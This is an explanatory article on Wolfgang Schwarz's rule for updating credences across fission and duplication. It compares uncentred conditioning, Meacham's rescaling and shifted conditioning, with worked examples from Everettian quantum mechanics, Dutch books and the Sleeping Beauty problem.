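# Wolfgang Schwarz on belief update across fission and duplication

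## What should the copies of a believer believe?

Belief update across fission is a problem in formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that uses probability theory to study rational belief. Fission here means any process that leaves one believer with two or more successors, whether or not they are the same person as the original. A duplicating teleporter would cause fission, and an ordinary laboratory measurement does too on one reading of quantum mechanics. The problem is how the successors' degrees of belief should relate to the original's. *Belief update across fission*, a 2015 article by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, proposed a general rule for such cases and argued that a popular older rule gets them wrong.

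In Schwarz's main example, a man called Fred lives on a planet named Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight, while Fred sleeps, a machine will scan his body, destroy it and send a signal to Monday, where he will wake in a body made from local matter. If a fair coin lands tails, the signal will also go to Tuesday, and a second successor will wake there. If it lands heads, nobody will wake on Tuesday. Fred knows all this before he falls asleep, but not how the coin will land, and his successors cannot tell the moons apart when they first wake. How confident should each successor be that he is on Monday, and that the coin landed heads? Should his confidence in heads change if he learns that he is on Monday?

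Schwarz does not address the question that much of the philosophical writing about such machines asks, which is whether Fred survives and which of the people who wake, if any, is Fred. Someone who thinks that Fred dies on Sunday and that two new people come into existence can still ask how their beliefs should relate to his. Schwarz asks the reader to imagine designing intelligent amoebae that regularly divide, and to consider which update process would make the best use of the information the parent had collected. The designer needs an answer whatever the right theory of amoeba identity is.

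### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about one's place in it

Formal epistemologists represent a degree of belief, or credence, as a probability between 0 and 1. The standard rule for learning is conditioning. When someone receives evidence E, their new credence in any proposition A should equal their old credence in A given E, so P₂(A) = P₁(A & E) / P₁(E), provided P₁(E) is above zero. For example, someone who has credence 1/6 that a fair die landed on six should raise it to 1/3 on learning that the die landed on an even number. Conditioning reduces the credence in possibilities that conflict with the evidence to zero and keeps the ratios between the others the same.

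Fred's successors don't know how the die landed, which is a fact about how the world is, and they also don't know their own place in the world. If one of them learns that the coin landed tails, he knows that the universe contains a waking on Monday and a waking on Tuesday. Even if he knows every other fact about both moons, he can still wonder which waking is his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates this kind of ignorance with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. Perry believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe that he himself was making it.

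Philosophers model such beliefs by assigning credence to centred propositions, whose truth can vary within a single world depending on who and when one is. Examples are "It is Monday" and "I am on the moon Monday". An uncentred proposition, such as "the coin landed tails", has the same truth value at every location in a world. A centred world is a complete world together with a location in it, and is the most specific kind of possibility.

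Plain conditioning fails once centred propositions are included, because it only removes possibilities and so never lowers a credence of 1. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, gives an everyday example. A person watching an accurate clock is certain that it is 9:00, and conditioning would keep them certain of this when the clock reads 9:01. Similarly, Fred is certain before he falls asleep that he is on the planet Sunday, but his successors ought to be certain that they are not. They also cannot condition on the evidence "I am on Monday", because Fred gave that proposition credence 0 and the formula would require dividing by 0.

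In the blog post *How to change one's mind*, Schwarz distinguishes two kinds of rational belief change. A believer can learn something new about the present situation, or the situation can change and the believer has to adjust. Conditioning is the rule for the first kind, but it doesn't account for the fact that believers move.

### Uncentred conditioning

One natural repair, uncentred conditioning, keeps conditioning for beliefs about the world, where it always worked, and treats location separately. The believer first sets aside every opinion about location and keeps only the credences about which world is actual. The believer then finds the strongest uncentred proposition that the new evidence entails. If the evidence is "I see a red light", that proposition is roughly "someone, at some time, sees a red light in just these circumstances". Conditioning on this proposition eliminates the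 worlds where nobody ever has that evidence. Finally, the believer works out where he or she could be within each remaining world.

The case for the rule is strongest when the evidence fits exactly one location in every world that remains possible. Schwarz calls such evidence sufficient for self-location. The believer then knows where they would be in each world and is uncertain only about which world is actual. That is an uncentred question, and conditioning on what the evidence implies about the world seems the obvious way to answer it.

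Meacham adds an argument from stability. Suppose that at 9:00 the clock-watcher divides her credence equally between two worlds, A and B, with one possible location in each. By 9:01 new locations have replaced both of these, but her credences in A and B should presumably still be equal, since nothing has changed except the time. A rule that works directly on centred worlds does not guarantee this if it takes the credences she ought to have with no evidence and conditions them on everything she now knows. It needs an extra principle to tie the starting credence of A-at-9:01 to that of A-at-9:00. Uncentred conditioning needs no such principle in this case, because the worlds do not go out of date.

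The rule has many defenders, whose versions differ. Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, approaches it from computer science, with a model that assigns probabilities to runs, which are complete histories of a system, and conditions on the set of runs that pass through some point the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. When a single run contains several such points, the model does not specify how to divide the run's probability among them. Meacham does divide it, in proportion to the believer's starting credences, before any evidence. Rachael Briggs, in a 2010 article, separates a believer's state into an uncentred part, which evolves by conditioning, and a part that records how many locations in each world the believer might occupy. Briggs then compares two ways of combining them, one that leaves the credences of worlds alone and one that multiplies each by its number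 of locations. Schwarz also counts Michael Titelbaum's theory in this family, but notes that it allows some conditioning on centred propositions and may escape the objection below. The other versions differ mainly over evidence that leaves location open. They agree when the evidence settles location, and Schwarz's objection targets those cases.

Fred's own case already looks slightly lopsided under the rule, because learning one's location can leave the credence in tails above its Sunday value of 1/2 but never below it. If a successor learns that it is Monday, his credence in tails is again 1/2, since someone wakes on Monday however the coin lands and so no world is ruled out. If a successor learns that it is Tuesday, he is certain of tails.

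### Evidence that favours many worlds whatever it is

A case from physics shows the full extent of the fault. Before a measurement, quantum mechanics may describe a particle as being in a superposition of two states, M and T. On the usual view, the measurement yields one outcome or the other by chance. According to the Everett interpretation, both outcomes occur, each on its own branch of the universe. The observer branches too, so one successor sees the detector show M and another sees it show T.

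Suppose a physicist has credence 1/2 in the Everett interpretation, 1/4 in worlds where the only outcome will be M, and 1/4 in worlds where the only outcome will be T. She makes the measurement and sees M. Uncentred conditioning eliminates the worlds that contain no observation of M. All the Everett worlds contain one, so she rules out only the single-outcome T worlds. Her credence in Everett rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3.

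If she had seen T, she would have ruled out the single-outcome M worlds instead, and her credence in Everett would still be 2/3. She could have foreseen this before switching on the detector. If she repeats the experiment, with the single-outcome worlds evenly split each time, her credence rises to 4/5 after the second measurement, 8/9 after the third and 1024/1025 after the tenth. None of the results bears on whether the universe branches, and Schwarz remarks, "That does not seem rational."

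The argument for the rule wrongly infers that only the uncentred part of the physicist's evidence can bear on which world is actual. It is right that her evidence settles her location, since in an Everett world she is on the M branch and in a single-outcome world there is only one place to be. It is also right that her remaining uncertainty is only about which world is actual. But she has learned that she is looking at M herself, not just that the universe contains an observation of M somewhere. This excludes the T locations in the Everett worlds as well as those in the single-outcome worlds. Uncentred conditioning ignores the exclusion of the T locations in the Everett worlds, which would have counted against Everett. Schwarz credits Greaves (2007) with the general point that credences about the world should not always follow the uncentred evidence. *On the Everettian epistemic problem*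 examines how observations could support a theory on which every outcome happens.

The same trouble can arise without branching, as long as more than one of the possible pieces of evidence is true somewhere in the same world. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, gives a case with two fair coins and no copying. A sleeper wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory on Tuesday of the first waking. (This is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which the number of wakings depends on a coin.) The experimenter shows her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which is which. Suppose she sees heads. Her credence that the two coins match should surely stay at 1/2, since one fair coin carries no information about whether another agrees with it. But uncentred conditioning eliminates only the world where both coins landed tails.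 Three equally probable worlds remain, and the coins match in one of them, so her credence falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails. When the experimenter then tells her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2 on either day. She knows of both shifts in advance, and during the second she is awake with her memory intact.

Meacham had noticed the pattern in 2008 and accepted it. In his example, a person takes seriously both normal worlds and strange ones where scientists are about to create a brain in a vat for each experience the person might have in the next second. The person then tastes chocolate ice cream. This rules out many normal worlds, because nobody in them has that experience, but in every strange world some brain has it, so credence shifts towards the strange worlds. Meacham replies that the example is artificial because it includes only strange worlds that match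 whatever happens, while people with ordinary opinions would also take seriously plenty of strange worlds that do not match. This is a fair answer for brains in vats, but a much weaker one for the Everett interpretation, which supplies an observer for every outcome as part of its physics and which a person with ordinary scientific opinions may well take seriously.

### A sure loss, and a proof that there could be none

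Schwarz supports the intuition with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee a loss. The idea is that rationality should not require someone who cares only about money, and whose beliefs are coherent over time, to accept bets that she can see will lose her money whatever happens. Before the measurement, the physicist considers a bet that pays her $3 if Everett is false and costs her $3 if it is true. This bet is fair because her credence in Everett is 1/2. Afterwards, when her credence is 2/3, she considers a bet that pays $2 if Everett is true and costs $4 if it is false. This bet is also fair, since two thirds of $2 equals one third of $4.

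| | Everett true | Everett false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the measurement | −$3 | +$3 |
| Bet after the measurement | +$2 | −$4 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

She loses a dollar whatever the detector shows, and the bookmaker can plan the bets without knowing the result in advance. These totals count only the bets taken by the physicist and one of her successors. If Everett is right, the successor on the other branch also takes the second bet, and the dispute over counting copies is partly about whether to include that bet in the total.

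Briggs's 2010 article, however, proves that no such Dutch book is possible. Suppose a set of bets guaranteed a loss to someone who follows uncentred conditioning. Then one could construct a corresponding set against an imaginary agent who has no beliefs about location and updates by plain conditioning. But a theorem that Briggs credits to Paul Teller shows that such agents are immune to Dutch books, so the first set of bets cannot exist.

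In *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, Schwarz wrote of the conflict that "at least one of us must be wrong", then applied the translation to a simplified version of the case. There are three worlds, with credences 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The believer will see either M or T. Someone sees M in worlds one and two, and someone sees T in worlds one and three. The bets are the same as before, but now placed on world one. Since they concern only which world is actual, the translation leaves them unchanged, and the imaginary agent finds both fair, just as the real one does. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive propositions. "I see M" and "I see T" exclude each other, but their uncentred counterparts, "someone sees M" and "someone sees T", are both true in world one. The translated bets are therefore not a Dutch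 book in the sense the theorem covers, so the proof's final step, which infers that the real agent is safe because the imaginary one is, fails.

The reply removes the proof as an obstacle, and the sums in the table never depended on the proof. The reply also identifies the same overlap that raised the physicist's credence. The uncentred evidence for M and the uncentred evidence for T are both true if Everett is right, so neither can count against his view. A better rule would have to let believers condition on everything they learn, including where they are, while allowing that "I am on Sunday" can be true one night and false the next morning. Schwarz proposes dividing each possibility's credence among its successors first and conditioning afterwards.

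## Schwarz's rule: divide credence among the successors, then condition

The rule is simplest when nobody splits, and Schwarz first defended it for such cases in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012). Because a centred world is maximally specific, it determines the next point at which the person at its location will have updated beliefs. That point is the centred world's successor. The believer first moves the credence of each centred world to its successor, which Schwarz calls shifting, and then conditions on all the new evidence, including evidence about location. Together, these steps make up shifted conditioning.

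Suppose someone has credences 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in three centred worlds. Shifting gives each world's credence to its successor. If the new evidence fits all three successors, conditioning changes nothing. If it rules out the third, conditioning sets its credence to 0 and rescales the other two to 5/9 and 4/9.

Schwarz's rule handles the case of the clock-watcher, where plain conditioning failed. Her certainty that it is 9:00 becomes certainty that it is 9:01 before she takes in the new reading, so the reading does not contradict anything she believes. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, proposed an equivalent rule for believers who do not split. In his example, a woman thinks it equally likely that Mount St Helens is erupting now and that it will erupt a moment from now. Her credence that it has erupted is 1/2. A moment later it should be 1, even if she has seen and heard nothing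 of the volcano, and shifting alone produces that change.

Shifting depends on the changes of location the believer expected, not on the change that actually occurs. Someone who falls asleep unsure whether she will wake before or after midnight wakes with the same uncertainty, however long she has slept. According to Schwarz, engineers and computer scientists used something like this two-stage process long before philosophers rediscovered it.

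### Two successors, one inheritance

The simple rule fails in Fred's case. On Sunday his credence is 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. The heads possibility has one successor, who wakes on Monday. The tails possibility has two successors, and the simple rule gives each of them the full 1/2. The three credences add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

Schwarz's remedy is to divide the credence of a centred world among its successors, because "you can't bequeath more than you own". The fraction of v's credence that goes to w is the transition probability from v to w, written here as τ(v, w). For each v, these fractions add up to 1. The full rule is then:

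S(w) = Σᵥ P₁(v) × τ(v, w)

P₂(A) = S(A & E) / S(E), provided S(E) is above zero

The first line gives the shifted probability of w. For every centred world v in the same world as w, it multiplies the old credence in v by the fraction that goes to w, then adds up the results. The second line conditions these shifted probabilities on the evidence E in the ordinary way.

For Fred, nothing favours one tails successor over the other, so each transition probability from the tails possibility is 1/2.

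| | Heads, on Monday | Tails, on Monday | Tails, on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credence to every successor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credence divided among successors | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After learning "I am on Monday" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

So each successor wakes with credence 3/4 that it is Monday and 1/2 that the coin landed heads. Learning that it is Monday removes half of his credence in tails and none in heads, so his credence in heads rises to 2/3.

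That rise has an odd consequence, which Schwarz accepts. Suppose the moon Tuesday is much further away, and the successor on Monday tosses the coin himself to decide whether the signal goes on to Tuesday. Since only the Monday successor tosses a coin, he knows where he is. He should therefore have credence 2/3 that the coin will land heads, even though he knows it is fair and has not yet tossed it. Many readers will count this against the rule. Schwarz takes it to show that fission is a neglected way in which rational credence can differ from known chance.

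Schwarz's rule handles the physicist's case better than uncentred conditioning did. She begins with credence 1/2 in the Everett interpretation, and shifting divides this into 1/4 for the branch where she sees M and 1/4 for the branch where she sees T. The single-outcome worlds have 1/4 for M and 1/4 for T, as before. When she sees M, she eliminates both T possibilities. The two that remain have equal credence, so her credence in Everett is still 1/2, as it would be if she had seen T. After ten such measurements it is still 1/2, whereas uncentred conditioning raised it to 1024/1025.

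The general reason for this result is that no uncentred proposition can gain credence on every possible piece of evidence. Shifting moves credence only between locations in the same world, so it cannot change anyone's credence in an uncentred proposition. Conditioning then produces one of several possible new credences, depending on what the believer learns. The old credence is the average of these, weighted by the shifted probability of each piece of evidence, so they cannot all be higher than the old one.

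### Why divide instead of rescaling?

Meacham had also noticed that the credences of several successors can add up to more than 1, and proposed to rescale them. One version gives every successor the full credence of its predecessor and then rescales all the possibilities together. In a case like Fred's, each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. Meacham rejects this version because the believer's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking, even if the scientists told him beforehand exactly what he would experience.

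Meacham's preferred version rescales credences within each world separately, so that the successors in a world together keep the credence that the world had before. It agrees with Schwarz about Fred, giving 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and then 2/3 for heads when he learns that it is Monday. Meacham also proves that under this version a believer's credences about the world always lie within the range of the new credences that the possible evidence could produce, so credence in the Everett interpretation cannot rise on every possible observation the physicist might make.

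Schwarz's objection to Meacham's rule concerns beliefs about location. Suppose a universe contains three people, on planets X, Y and Z, and you have credence 1/3 in being each of them. The person on Y will soon learn that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X is about to split, and one successor will learn that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. Meacham's rule gives 1/3 to each of the four successors and then rescales, because the total is 4/3. Schwarz's rule divides the 1/3 for planet X between the two successors there.

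| | X, Monday | X, Tuesday | Y, Monday | Z, Tuesday | Credence in X after learning the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meacham | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Schwarz | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under Meacham's rule, your credence in being on the planet where someone splits rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever day you learn it is. This is the same fault that ruled out uncentred conditioning, though Schwarz grants that under Meacham's rule it appears only in more far-fetched situations. (Schwarz's comparison uses a corrected version of Meacham's published formula, and Meacham accepted the correction.)

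Meacham protects only beliefs about the world because successors always inhabit the same world as the original but can differ from the original in time and identity, so beliefs about time and identity ought to change. This explains why a belief about the time may change predictably. It does not explain why a belief about which planet you are on may do so in the three-planets example, where nobody moves to another planet. You know that the proposition "I am on planet X" will keep its truth value, and the case for keeping your belief in it stable seems as good as it is for a proposition about the world.

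### Moving credence and deleting possibilities

Conditioning deletes some possibilities and rescales the credence in the rest, while shifting moves each possibility's credence to other possibilities. David Lewis described an operation of the second type, called "imaging", in his 1976 work on conditionals. Imaging on a proposition moves the whole probability of each world where it is false to the most similar world where it is true. Suppose three worlds have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the proposition is false only in the third. Conditioning gives 5/9 and 4/9 to the first two. If the second world is the one most similar to the third, imaging gives them 0.5 each. Peter Gärdenfors later generalised the operation so that a world's probability could go to several others in fixed shares. Schwarz's shifting has this general form, except that the credence goes to later locations in the same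 world instead of to similar worlds.

Schwarz's 2016 blog post *Belief update* describes a rival family of rules, mentioning the name "generalized imaging". Under these rules, the believer estimates after the change how much time has passed and moves the old credences forward by that amount. Schwarz's rule also moves credences forward, but the earlier beliefs determine how far each one moves.

The post uses a medical coma to show why this matters. A patient is 90 per cent confident that she will wake after a week and 10 per cent confident that she will wake after a day. She also knows that on waking she will feel as if only a day or two has passed either way, so she ought to ignore the feeling. Suppose that, going by her sense of time alone, she would give 90 per cent to one day and 1 per cent to a week. The rival rule multiplies her earlier credences by these figures, which gives 0.1 × 0.9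 = 0.09 for a day and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a week. She ends up ten times as confident of the day as of the week. Shifted conditioning moves her credence in each possibility to the waking in that possibility, and leaves her 90 per cent confident of the week.

### What transition probabilities are

Transition probabilities express norms about what successors should believe before they have any evidence of where they are. It would be unreasonable for both of Fred's tails successors to wake up certain that they were on Monday, and an even division avoids this. Transition probabilities obey the laws of probability, but Schwarz says they are neither degrees of belief nor objective chances. If the coin lands tails, someone will certainly wake on each moon, and no chance process selects one of them.

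Equal shares may not always be right. Derek Parfit convinced many philosophers that survival comes in degrees, and one might argue that a successor who is less of a continuation of the original should receive less credence. Schwarz would also favour ordinary successors over those in sceptical scenarios, such as brains in vats. A range of divisions may often be permissible. In this respect transition probabilities resemble prior credences, those a believer should have before any evidence. Schwarz suspects that the two ranges coincide, but does not build this into the rule. In a comment under the earlier post *How to change one's mind*, Schwarz wrote that some distributions are "clearly crazy" but that there is little ground to choose between some others. Schwarz also agreed there that "successor" was a placeholder for a notion still to be worked out.

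The rule therefore gives definite numbers only after someone decides who counts as a successor and how much credence each receives. The stability argument does not depend on those decisions, since it requires only that the fractions add up to 1.

### Branch weights

Everettians cannot give every branch an equal share, because the theory does not fix how many branches there are. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains that a description at one scale may contain 100 branches where a finer description contains 10,000, and that the proportions need not stay even roughly the same. But the theory assigns each branch an amplitude, a complex number whose squared modulus is the branch weight. Physicists derive predictions from quantum mechanics using the Born rule, which equates the probability of an outcome with its branch weight. For laboratory results to support quantum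 mechanics in the usual way, an Everettian needs transition probabilities that equal the branch weights.

Suppose a physicist divides her credence equally between two Everettian hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. Outcome O has branch weight 0.2 according to H₁ and 0.6 according to H₂. Shifting gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to H₁ with O, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to H₂ with O. If she sees O, her credence in H₂ rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. She would get the same results by treating the branch weights as ordinary chances. If she instead split her credence in each hypothesis equally between O and not-O, her credence in H₂ would stay at 0.5 whatever she saw.

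Adlam (2014) argues in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* that no experiment could do so. On Adlam's view, an observer in an Everettian world learns only which branch she is on, and learning her location should never change her credences about the world. Adlam considers a rule from Greaves that would allow such changes, but objects that it rescales over a growing set of locations, so credence in repeated branching would climb towards certainty. Schwarz's rule avoids this objection because it divides the credence of a branching world among its successors before conditioning, so extra branches add nothing to the total.

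This still does not explain why the fractions should match the weights. Schwarz offers no justification, and he doubts both that the match is a basic norm of rationality and that it can be derived from practical considerations.

Greaves (2004), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, approaches the question through action. Greaves proposes that someone about to split should care about each of her futures in proportion to its weight. David Deutsch and Wallace had tried to prove that a rational agent in an Everettian world must act as if the Born rule were true. Their proof assumes that the agent is indifferent between two bets that measure the same quantity on the same quantum state for the same rewards, even if the methods of measurement differ. Greaves finds this hard to justify if the agent is not uncertain about what will happen, and so accepts the Born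 rule as "something of a primitive". Adlam objects that the decision-theoretic approach does not secure the usual connection between rational belief and truth. This is a serious gap for Schwarz, since transition probabilities have to guide belief as well as action.

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue directly from belief. Their main principle is that one's credence in being a particular one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on what happens elsewhere. In their example, a device measures Alice's particle, which has equal weights for "up" and "down", but Alice has not looked at the result. If it was "up", a second device measures Bob's particle. There are now three branches, two of which have "up" for Alice's particle. Counting branches would lower her credence in "down"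 from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing about her or her device has changed. The principle keeps it at 1/2, the weight of the "down" branch.

Sebens and Carroll assume that the whole universe branches whenever any part of it does, so several copies of Alice already exist before the news reaches her. They acknowledge that Wallace favours a different picture. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) gives up trying to derive the Born rule and adds it to Everettian quantum mechanics as a postulate.

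### Can anyone be uncertain before the split?

Suppose Fred knows on Sunday that he will wake on both moons. Schwarz thinks Fred has nothing to be uncertain about that day, since he is not missing any information about his situation. Sebens and Carroll agree about an ideal physicist who knows the quantum state, and think she is uncertain only after the branching and before she registers the result. Branching takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds and a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so they expect real observers to pass through this stage of uncertainty. Schwarz's shifted probabilities can be read as the appropriate credences for this stage, but his rule works whether or not the stage exists.

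Other philosophers hold that Fred can be uncertain on Sunday. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), Lewis argued that a case like this involves two people all along, who share one body until the split. On this view, Fred could wonder which of the two he is. Everettians face a similar choice about whether worlds split or are separate throughout but share their earlier parts. Wallace calls the matter controversial and doubts that there is a fact about which description is right.

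Schwarz uses "Ockhamism" for the view that every maximally specific possibility has a single, unbranching future. The term comes from Arthur Prior's work on the logic of time. The view does not require Lewis's account of persons. One can represent an Ockhamist possibility as a centred world paired with one of the branches that lead out of it.

In the original case, where a coin decides whether Fred splits, an Ockhamist distinguishes three possibilities for Fred on Sunday. Fred has credence 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails with a future on Monday, and 1/4 in tails with a future on Tuesday. Each possibility has exactly one successor, so the simple version of the rule applies and each successor gets the credence of the possibility it succeeds. Without Ockhamism, Fred has credence 1/2 in a single tails possibility, and the rule multiplies it by 1/2 for each successor. An Ockhamist Fred does the same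 multiplication on Sunday, when he divides his credence in tails between its two futures. The results always agree if the Ockhamist divides credence among futures in proportion to the transition probabilities. An Everettian who adopts Ockhamism still has to explain why those proportions should equal the branch weights.

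## Does the number of copies count?

Schwarz defends shifted conditioning with the same arguments about stability, betting and accuracy that philosophers have long used to defend ordinary conditioning. The stability argument already counts against uncentred conditioning and Meacham's rule because, unlike shifted conditioning, both can force a believer's credence in a proposition to rise whatever she learns, even if the proposition's truth value is certain not to change.

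The arguments from betting and accuracy are straightforward when nobody splits, but when somebody does, they support Schwarz's rule only if one averages the copies' payoffs or accuracy scores instead of adding them up.

### Betting and accuracy when nobody splits

Schwarz proves that a follower of the rule is safe from Dutch books by replacing each later bet with an earlier one. Suppose she will accept a certain bet on A if she learns E. A bookmaker could have offered her a bet beforehand on whether A will be true, with the same payoffs, that is called off unless she learns E. Under the rule, her later credence in A equals her earlier credence that A will be true given that she will learn E, so she finds the earlier bet acceptable if she would accept the later one. Any series of bets that guaranteed her a loss could therefore be replaced by a set of bets, all offered at once, that also guaranteed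 a loss. John Kemeny proved in 1955 that no such set exists for someone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

Fred's case illustrates the translation if, as Ockhamists hold, each of his Sunday possibilities has a single future. A successor who knows that it is Monday has credence 2/3 in heads, so he considers it fair to take a bet that pays $2 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The Sunday version of the bet has the same stakes but is cancelled if he wakes on Tuesday. On Sunday, Fred has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in tails with a future on Monday. The expected value of the Sunday bet is therefore 1/2 × $2 − 1/4 × $4, which is zero, so he considers it fair too.

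The argument from accuracy concerns which new credences can be expected, on the basis of the old ones, to come closest to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the sum of squared errors. If a believer has credence c in A, her squared error is (1 − c)² when A is true and c² when it is false. Let x be the shifted probability of A given the new evidence. The expected error is then x(1 − c)² + (1 − x)c², which is smallest when c equals x, the credence given by shifted conditioning. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, extends the result to every "strictly proper" measure, meaning one on which any set of probabilities has a lower expected error than every other set when the expectation is calculated with those same probabilities.

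### Averaging or adding up

If the coin lands tails, two of Fred's successors hold the new credences, and each has his own error. One can average or add the two errors. The table compares two sets of credences for the successors, each listed in the order heads on Monday, tails on Monday, tails on Tuesday. Lower scores are better.

| Credences | Error if heads | Error of each successor if tails | Expected error, averaging | Expected error, adding |
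|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.063 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

Schwarz's answer gives the best possible credences under averaging. Under adding, the best possible credence in heads is 1/3, because every successor gets the full weight of the original and so the three possibilities count equally.

The same choice arises with bets. On Sunday Fred should accept a deal that pays $10 on tails and costs $9 on heads. His successors still have credence 1/2 in heads when they wake, so each should accept a deal that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails.

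| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fred on Sunday | −$9 | +$10 |
| Successor on Monday | +$8 | −$7 |
| Successor on Tuesday | none | −$7 |
| Total, adding | −$1 | −$4 |
| Total, averaging over successors | −$1 | +$3 |

Schwarz's rule leads to a sure loss if one adds up all the bets. Adding them up also removes the sure loss that counted against uncentred conditioning. If the Everett interpretation is true, the physicist loses $3 on her first bet, but her two successors win $2 each, for a total gain of $1.

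Schwarz points out that Fred's bets concern only the coin, so if they refuted shifted conditioning, they would also refute ordinary conditioning for beliefs about the world. He then describes three separate players who bet on a fair coin. The first takes Fred's Sunday deal, and the other two take the deal his successors accept. If the coin lands tails, all three belong to a "group", and if it lands heads, the group consists of the first player and one of the others, chosen at random. The group is certain to lose money, either $1 or $4, yet no player who cares only about his own winnings has made a mistake.

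This is a good reply if each successor keeps his own money, but it would not help a Fred who wanted to maximize his successors' combined wealth. Such a Fred would have reason to refuse the first deal, or to want his successors to refuse theirs, because of the number of times someone will place the second bet. He could have this reason without changing his mind about the coin.

The 2025 paper adds two arguments against summing. Schwarz observes that under summing, Fred's credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 overnight, although he knew everything he would experience on waking. Someone undecided about the Everett interpretation would likewise grow more confident of it merely because it says people often split. This conflicts with Reflection, the principle that one's credence in a proposition about the world should equal the credence one expects to have later.

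Schwarz's other argument is that summing makes the number of believers matter in the wrong way. If accuracy scores are positive, ten copies who score 0.2 each have a total of 2, which beats one accurate believer who scores 0.9. If scores are negative, ten copies who score −0.1 each have a total of −1, which is worse than one believer who scores −0.9. This is the weaker argument, because Fred is not choosing whether to split. Adding a constant to every score changes which population has the better total, but not which credences are best for a given population when scores are summed.

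Schwarz grants that accuracy cannot settle whether to average or add, since the dispute is over how to measure accuracy. The case for averaging therefore depends on Reflection and stability, and someone who accepted neither could consistently add instead.

### Sleeping Beauty

The same choice arises in a puzzle that involves no copying. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, knowing that experimenters will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, reset her mind that night to its state on Monday morning, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes on Monday, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

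Adam Elga, who brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention in 2000, answered 1/3. The experimenters could leave the toss until Monday night, so if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should give heads 1/2. Learning this rules out only tails on Tuesday, so she must already have thought heads and tails on Monday equally likely. She also thought tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday equally likely, so each of the three possibilities had credence 1/3. Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Cozic, in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, keeps it at 1/2 both times by using imaging to update on the day, which moves the credence in tails on Tuesday to tails on Monday.

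Schwarz's rule gives Lewis's numbers for Fred. But in the 2015 paper Schwarz denied that the rule alone settles Beauty's case. Applied strictly, it would make her certain on Monday that it is Monday and, if she wakes again, certain on Tuesday that it is Tuesday. This is impossible because the reset makes her wake with the same beliefs on both days. That left the further question of what she should do when she cannot update in the best way.

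Schwarz takes up that question in the 2025 paper. If Beauty adopts the credences that are best for Monday alone, she gives 1/2 to heads and is certain that it is Monday. If the coin lands tails, she will be just as certain on Tuesday that it is Monday, and she will be wrong. Whatever update she makes on Sunday night will fix her beliefs on both days, so Schwarz treats the reset as a kind of fission and counts both wakings as successors of her Sunday state. Averaging over the successors gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each tails waking, and conditioning on "it is Monday" then raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Summing over them instead gives 1/3 to each of the three wakings, which is Elga's answer.

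Schwarz's blog post *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* reaches a credence of 1/2 in heads without appealing to fission. Suppose you know when you go to bed that a noise will wake you at 2 am if either of two coin tosses lands heads, and at 3 am otherwise. If you wake with no useful sense of how long you slept, you should be 3/4 confident that it is 2 am. Treating Beauty as having lost track of time in the same way gives her a credence of 3/4 that it is Monday, which is also what averaging gives.

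The comparison with Fred is weaker for bets, because all of Beauty's bets are paid from one account. Schwarz concedes that a bookmaker can exploit a Beauty who gives heads 1/2, and blames the reset, which forces her to depart from the ideal. A Beauty who gives heads 1/3 can also be exploited. On Sunday she accepts a deal that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. On Monday she accepts one that costs $9 on heads and pays $6 on tails, so she loses $1 either way. She could infer the day from an offer made only on Monday, so Schwarz has the bookmaker repeat it at every waking and pay out on tails only if she accepts both times. She still loses $1, provided she is confident enough that she will also accept at the other waking.

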